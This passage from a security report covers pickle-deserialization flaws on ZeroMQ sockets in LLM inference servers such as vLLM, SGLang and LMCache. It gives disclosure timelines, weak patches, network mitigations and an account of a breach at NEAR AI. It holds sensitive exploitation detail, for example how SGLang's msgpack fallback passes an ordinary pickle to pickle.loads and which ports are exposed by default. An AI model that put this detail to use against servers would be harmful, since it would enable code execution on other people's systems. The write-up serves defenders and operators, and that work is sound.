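The databases also differ on which versions are affected. OSV gives 0.8.5.post1 as the last affected version, while the package data in GCVE's copy of the advisory gives 0.10.0 as the first fixed one. The OSV figure was probably the newest release when the advisory came out, and since no fix was planned, there was no reason to expect the next one to be safe.

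The 0.10.0 figure is more plausible, but vLLM didn't finish removing V0 until version 0.11.0, in October 2025. The documentation for version 0.10.2 still includes the source of V0's multiprocessing engine. The developers removed V0 in stages, so the vulnerable path may already have been gone or unreachable in 0.10.0, but the advisory doesn't link to a change that would confirm this. Version 0.11.0 is the safer minimum for anyone who had relied on V0.

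The vLLM engine affected by CVE-2025-30165 no longer exists, but NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, last modified in June 2026, still reports the decision not to fix the flaw. A reader could easily conclude that current versions of vLLM are vulnerable.

### Limiting who can connect

Operators can restrict the network without waiting for a developer to change the code. This makes the socket harder to reach, but leaves pickle in place for anyone who gets through. The main options protect against different attackers:

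| Measure | Blocks other machines | Blocks other users on the same machine | Encrypts traffic | Works across machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localhost address | Yes | No | No | No |
| ZeroMQ's `ipc` transport | Yes | Yes, with suitable file permissions | No | No |
| Firewall | Yes, except those it allows | Usually not | No | Yes |
| CURVE | Yes, without the right key | Yes, without the right key | Yes | Yes |

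For an engine on one machine, `ipc` is often better than localhost. The ZeroMQ manual page *ZMQ_IPC(7)* describes it as a transport between local processes on systems that provide UNIX domain sockets. The operator can use file permissions on these sockets to keep other users out, which isn't possible with a localhost address.

Neither works for an engine that spans several machines. A worker on a second machine can't reach a socket that listens only on the first machine's localhost, because "localhost" refers to the machine using the name. At least one socket has to listen on an address the other machines can reach. Binding it to one specific network interface lets the engine use a private network without also listening on a public one.

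Operators should check that the setting has this effect. Another vLLM advisory describes a cache transfer component whose `--kv-ip` option lets operators choose a private address. PyTorch's `TCPStore`, which handled the connection, used that address only on the client side and listened on every interface. PyTorch's developers considered this intentional, so vLLM added a workaround to bind the socket to the chosen interface.

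A firewall can allow connections only from machines in the cluster, but it can't distinguish the engine's worker from a malicious program on the same machine. Blocking incoming traffic would also not have fully protected vLLM's V0 engine, because its secondary hosts opened the connections themselves and could have connected to an attacker impersonating the primary.

CURVE deals with that case because the connecting program checks the server's key. Jupyter's guide *Transport security for kernels* describes a setup in which the program that manages a notebook's processes generates a pair of keys and writes them to a connection file. Clients must have the correct server public key, and ZeroMQ drops other connections before it delivers any data. The "public" key has to stay private here, since it lets a client connect. An engine could instead keep a list of the client keys it accepts.

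CURVE also uses new session keys for each connection, so an attacker can't replay recorded messages as they could with a basic HMAC. But it works only over TCP, requires a ZeroMQ build that includes the libsodium cryptography library, and leaves the operator to distribute the keys. If an attacker takes over a machine that holds valid keys, the other machines will still unpickle what it sends.

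## Where fixes were missing or incomplete: Sarathi-Serve, SGLang and LMCache

When Oligo Security published its ShadowMQ findings in November 2025, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve was still unpatched and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed Sarathi-Serve since. Research prototypes often get little maintenance after publication, so a fix may never come. Anyone still running it should assume that its ZeroMQ sockets unpickle whatever they receive, and keep them off any shared network.

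SGLang matters more because companies use it in production and its developers keep adding features. In 2026, researchers found pickle deserialization on four more of its ZeroMQ sockets.

### The broker that ignored its own setting

SGLang can generate images and video as well as text. Its multimodal server takes requests over HTTP and also starts a broker that accepts jobs over ZeroMQ and passes them to the scheduler. On 4 February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, a cloud security company, found that anyone who could reach the broker could run code on the server. The flaw is CVE-2026-3059.

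Orca traced the path from startup to the unsafe call:

1. An operator starts the multimodal server, which starts the broker automatically.
2. The broker takes the port one above the HTTP port. SGLang's default HTTP port is 30000, so the broker normally gets 30001.
3. It opens its socket on `tcp://*`, which means every network interface.
4. When a message arrives, it hands the bytes straight to `pickle.loads()`.
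5. It forwards the resulting request to the scheduler and sends back a pickled reply.

The broker had an error handler for bad messages, but by the time it caught anything, an attacker's code would already have run.

SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, `broker_host`, but the broker ignored both it and the main `--host` option. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, by another team that found the same flaw independently, confirms that the broker listened on every interface regardless of these settings. An operator could restrict the HTTP server to localhost, check that it refused outside connections, and still have an exposed ZeroMQ port.

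SGLang's developers added the broker on 5 November 2025, after Meta, NVIDIA and vLLM had dealt with their own cases, and released it the next day in version 0.5.5.

Orca found the same combination in a second part of SGLang (CVE-2026-3060). SGLang can run a model's encoder, which processes inputs such as images, separately from the rest of the model. If the operator chooses the `zmq_to_scheduler` option, SGLang sends the encoder's results over ZeroMQ, and the receiver unpickled them. Orca scored both flaws 9.8, but a default server that handles only text opens neither socket.

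### Five weeks without a reply

Stepansky reported the broker flaw to SGLang through GitHub on the day of its discovery. A second report went to CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates between people who find vulnerabilities and the developers who fix them. CERT/CC invited SGLang to join the case on 9 February and wrote to the maintainers directly on 17 February. According to Orca, it also asked CISA for help. No maintainer answered. CERT/CC published the flaws on 12 March, together with CVE-2026-3989, a less serious flaw that its researcher Christopher Cullen had found in a script for replaying crash dumps.

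The project was active during those five weeks, with two new versions in its release history (SGLang, 2026). A contributor proposed a fix only a week after the flaws became public. Meta had fixed Llama Stack within eleven days of a private report, but the private reports to SGLang don't seem to have reached anyone who would act on them.

Antiproof had reported the same vulnerable broker to SGLang on 10 March, so two teams found it independently within five weeks of each other. An attacker could presumably have found it too, although Orca knew of no attacks at the time.

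When SGLang merged the fix, Cullen asked in the discussion for someone from the project to join CERT/CC's platform before the next disclosure. CERT/CC published three more sets of SGLang flaws, one in May and two in July, and received no reply from the maintainers about any of them.

### A patch that fell back to pickle

While waiting for an answer, Cullen wrote a patch. It made the broker listen on localhost unless `broker_host` gave another address, and it replaced pickle with msgpack, but kept pickle for messages that msgpack couldn't read. Simplified, the receiving side looked like this:

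```python
def unpack(data):
    try:
        return msgpack.unpackb(data)
    except Exception:
        return pickle.loads(data)
```

The fallback allowed older components to keep sending pickles during the changeover, but it also lets the sender choose which branch runs. Pickles in the modern formats begin with the byte 0x80, which in msgpack stands for an empty map. The msgpack reader therefore reads that byte as a complete message and raises an error because more bytes follow. The function then passes the same bytes to `pickle.loads()`, so an attacker could send an ordinary pickle without doing anything special to get past msgpack.

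Orca considers the fallback acceptable as long as the broker listens only on localhost. That seems right for a temporary patch, but it leaves the localhost binding as the only protection against remote attackers. The patch also fixed the `broker_host` setting, which had not worked before. An operator who used it to accept jobs from another machine would have made the vulnerability remotely exploitable again.

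SGLang's code for loading new model weights could similarly fall back to a PyTorch loading mode that allows pickle's function calls, according to CERT/CC, which disclosed the flaw in late July as CVE-2026-15976.

### Filtering what a pickle can call

The public fix began as a smaller change. Pull request 20904, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026), proposed keeping pickle but filtering it with `SafeUnpickler`, a class SGLang already had.

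Python allows this kind of filter because its unpickler looks up every function and class through one method, `find_class()`. A developer can override that method to check each name against a list and raise an error if the name is forbidden. The `Greeting` pickle from the Llama Stack example refers to `open`, so a filter that rejects that name stops the unpickler before it calls anything.

The filter's strength depends on its list. A denylist blocks known dangerous functions and allows the rest, so it fails if the developers miss one, and a Python installation with PyTorch has a great many functions to consider. An allowlist blocks everything that isn't on it. SGLang used both, but its allowlist matched module names by prefix, so a single entry could allow a whole package.

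A reviewer, ShangmingCai, asked how much slowdown the filter would cause. zwang86 timed 100,000 loads of each of four sample messages. With the filter, the load time rose from 189 to 512 nanoseconds for the smallest message, which was 31 bytes, and from 11,122 to 11,580 nanoseconds for a list of a thousand integers. The filter added about 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message regardless of size, so at least 2,000 messages would be needed to add a millisecond. ShangmingCai agreed that this was negligible.

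Another reviewer, kpham-sgl, raised the more serious objection that attackers could bypass the lists however tightly the developers controlled them, and that extending the lists would become "a game of cat and mouse". The comment included an example bypass that Anthropic's Claude had suggested.

This may be too pessimistic about a short allowlist of exact names, but it was right about SGLang's filter. Four months later, CERT/CC disclosed CVE-2026-15969, which let a crafted pickle bypass `SafeUnpickler`'s denylist and run commands. The pickle went through the same filter, but it arrived through an HTTP endpoint for loading adapters (small sets of add-on weights) rather than through ZeroMQ. NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in its own restricted unpickler at about the same time.

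### msgpack or HMAC?

Both developers agreed that the network sockets needed something stronger. zwang86 preferred msgpack because it removes the ability to run code "from the root", but warned that it can't carry PyTorch tensors directly, so each component would need separate work. kpham-sgl preferred to sign the pickles with an HMAC, as TensorRT-LLM does. SGLang could generate a key at startup and pass it to the other machines in an environment variable. Signing would also cover the other `recv_pyobj()` calls in the code. zwang86 replied that creating, distributing and replacing keys would be no simpler than switching to msgpack.

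Orca had counted more than 20 calls to `pickle.loads()` in SGLang. Some may only read trusted data, but somebody has to check each one. With so many calls to replace, an HMAC looks like the better stopgap, since the developers could have added it without redesigning any messages. Switching to msgpack is better in the long term, because an attacker who stole the HMAC key could still run code. The developers moved the discussion to Slack, and by July SGLang had started converting its code to msgpack.

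ShangmingCai also doubted that the flaws were as severe as the CVEs suggested, because inference servers usually run in data centers with private or guarded networks. This is a fair point about the scores, since a 9.8 is based on an attacker who can reach the socket, and many can't. But a private network doesn't protect the server from a compromised machine or container inside it, and SGLang's own instructions made exposure more likely. Antiproof found that every serving example in the official installation guide sets the server to listen on all interfaces.

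### Did version 0.5.10 close the sockets?

zwang86 kept the filter only for the crash-dump script, which has to read existing pickle files. To exploit the script's flaw, an attacker must plant a file and wait for a developer to load it. zwang86 removed the changes to the network sockets and planned to fix the sockets with msgpack in later pull requests. SGLang merged pull request 20904 on 27 March and released version 0.5.10 on 5 April.

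Two days later, CERT/CC updated its advisory to say that 0.5.10 fixes all three flaws. The only pull request it cites is 20904, which fixed just the script. The developers may have fixed the other two flaws separately in the nine days between the merge and the release.

Even if 0.5.10 fixed the broker, the multimodal scheduler next to it was still unpickling messages. zwang86's first draft had also filtered the scheduler's one `pickle.loads()` call, but that change was removed with the rest. The call appears to be the one behind CVE-2026-7301, which became public in May, and GitLab lists versions up to 0.5.12 as affected. An operator who relies on 0.5.10 should at least check whether the port above the HTTP port accepts connections from another machine.

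In April, a developer noticed that a merge on a side branch had silently dropped 137 lines, including the script's new safe loading function. The main branch still had the function.

### Two more sockets

CVE-2026-7301 affects the socket on which the multimodal scheduler receives work. According to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), the scheduler listens on all interfaces by default. Antiproof, which found the flaw, says the code defaults to 127.0.0.1 and that outsiders can reach the socket only if the operator sets `--host 0.0.0.0`. Antiproof's account is more precise, but an operator who followed the installation guide would have been exposed either way.

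Antiproof's other two findings did not involve ZeroMQ. One let an attacker write files anywhere the server could. The other was in an option that lets users send a function to adjust the model's output. SGLang loaded that function with dill, an extension of pickle. The option is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends it for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

The July flaw, CVE-2026-14890, was in a backup system for models with many "experts", which are sub-networks that an engine can spread over several GPUs. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes a socket on an external address that accepted pickles from anyone. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.1.

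| Flaw | Socket | What exposes it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3059 | Multimodal broker | Running the multimodal server | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-3060 | Encoder receiver | Choosing ZeroMQ for encoder results | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-7301 | Multimodal scheduler | Running the multimodal server with a reachable `--host` | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-14890 | Expert backup | Turning on expert backup | 9.1 |

SGLang had no patch for the expert backup flaw when CERT/CC published it on 16 July. CERT/CC advised operators to restrict network access and change `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to false in SGLang's code. The setting was still true by default on 30 July, so the work on msgpack had not yet protected anyone who kept the defaults.

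It is unclear whether that is still the default. SGLang's *Environment Variables*, the project's list of settings as of early December 2026, has no entry for `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC`. The developers may have removed the setting along with pickle, or they may never have documented it. According to SGLang, a server now refuses to start if a variable defined in that part of the code has a value of the wrong type. Setting `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to `abc` should therefore keep a recent server from starting if the variable still exists.

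### LMCache: one message type was enough

A project that uses a safer format such as msgpack for most of its messages still has the flaw if the receiver unpickles even one part of one message.

LMCache, which stores and shares the KV cache for engines such as vLLM, can run as a separate server that the engine's workers reach over ZeroMQ. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), this server passed one type of message to pickle while reading the arguments, before it checked the message's type. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October as CVE-2026-105192.

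JFrog's score of 9.8 applies to a server that other machines can reach. By default, LMCache's server listens only on localhost, and LMCache running inside a single vLLM process doesn't open the port at all. But LMCache's example deployment for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, makes the server listen on every interface. The process also runs as root in the official container images, so an attacker would have full control inside the container. SGLang's scheduler also had a safe default in its code but an unsafe example that people copy.

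The flaw affected every version from 0.3.9 to 0.5.5, and no fixed version existed on the day of disclosure. The release candidates for 0.5.6 still had it. They included a different security change, which stopped an administrative HTTP server from listening on every interface, so someone reading their release notes could wrongly conclude that the flaw was fixed.

KTransformers and LMDeploy, two other inference engines, had more familiar versions of the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes a KTransformers scheduler that unpickled messages received on any network interface. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail*, LMDeploy's receiver checked each message's class only after `recv_pyobj()` had unpickled it. Llama Stack had made the same mistake two years earlier.

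### The breach at NEAR AI

In November 2026, attackers used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang to break into NEAR AI, a company that sells access to AI models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attackers ran code on one inference server and from there reached part of the company's infrastructure.

The attackers downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users and, in some cases, their plans and balances. They also reached 18 AI agents on an older system and took chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers had API keys exposed in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the attackers had opened stored conversations or uploaded files from its chat service.

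On 8 November the attackers could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in "confidential" mode. That mode uses hardware to protect data from the machine's owner and from other software on the host. It didn't help here because SGLang was running inside the protected area and had to read each prompt to answer it.

NEAR AI does not give a CVE number or mention ZeroMQ or pickle, so the breach can't be counted as a ShadowMQ attack. In 2026, SGLang had other flaws that allowed code execution, including some through its HTTP API. NEAR AI fixed its own servers and reported the flaw to SGLang, which suggests the developers may not have known about it yet.
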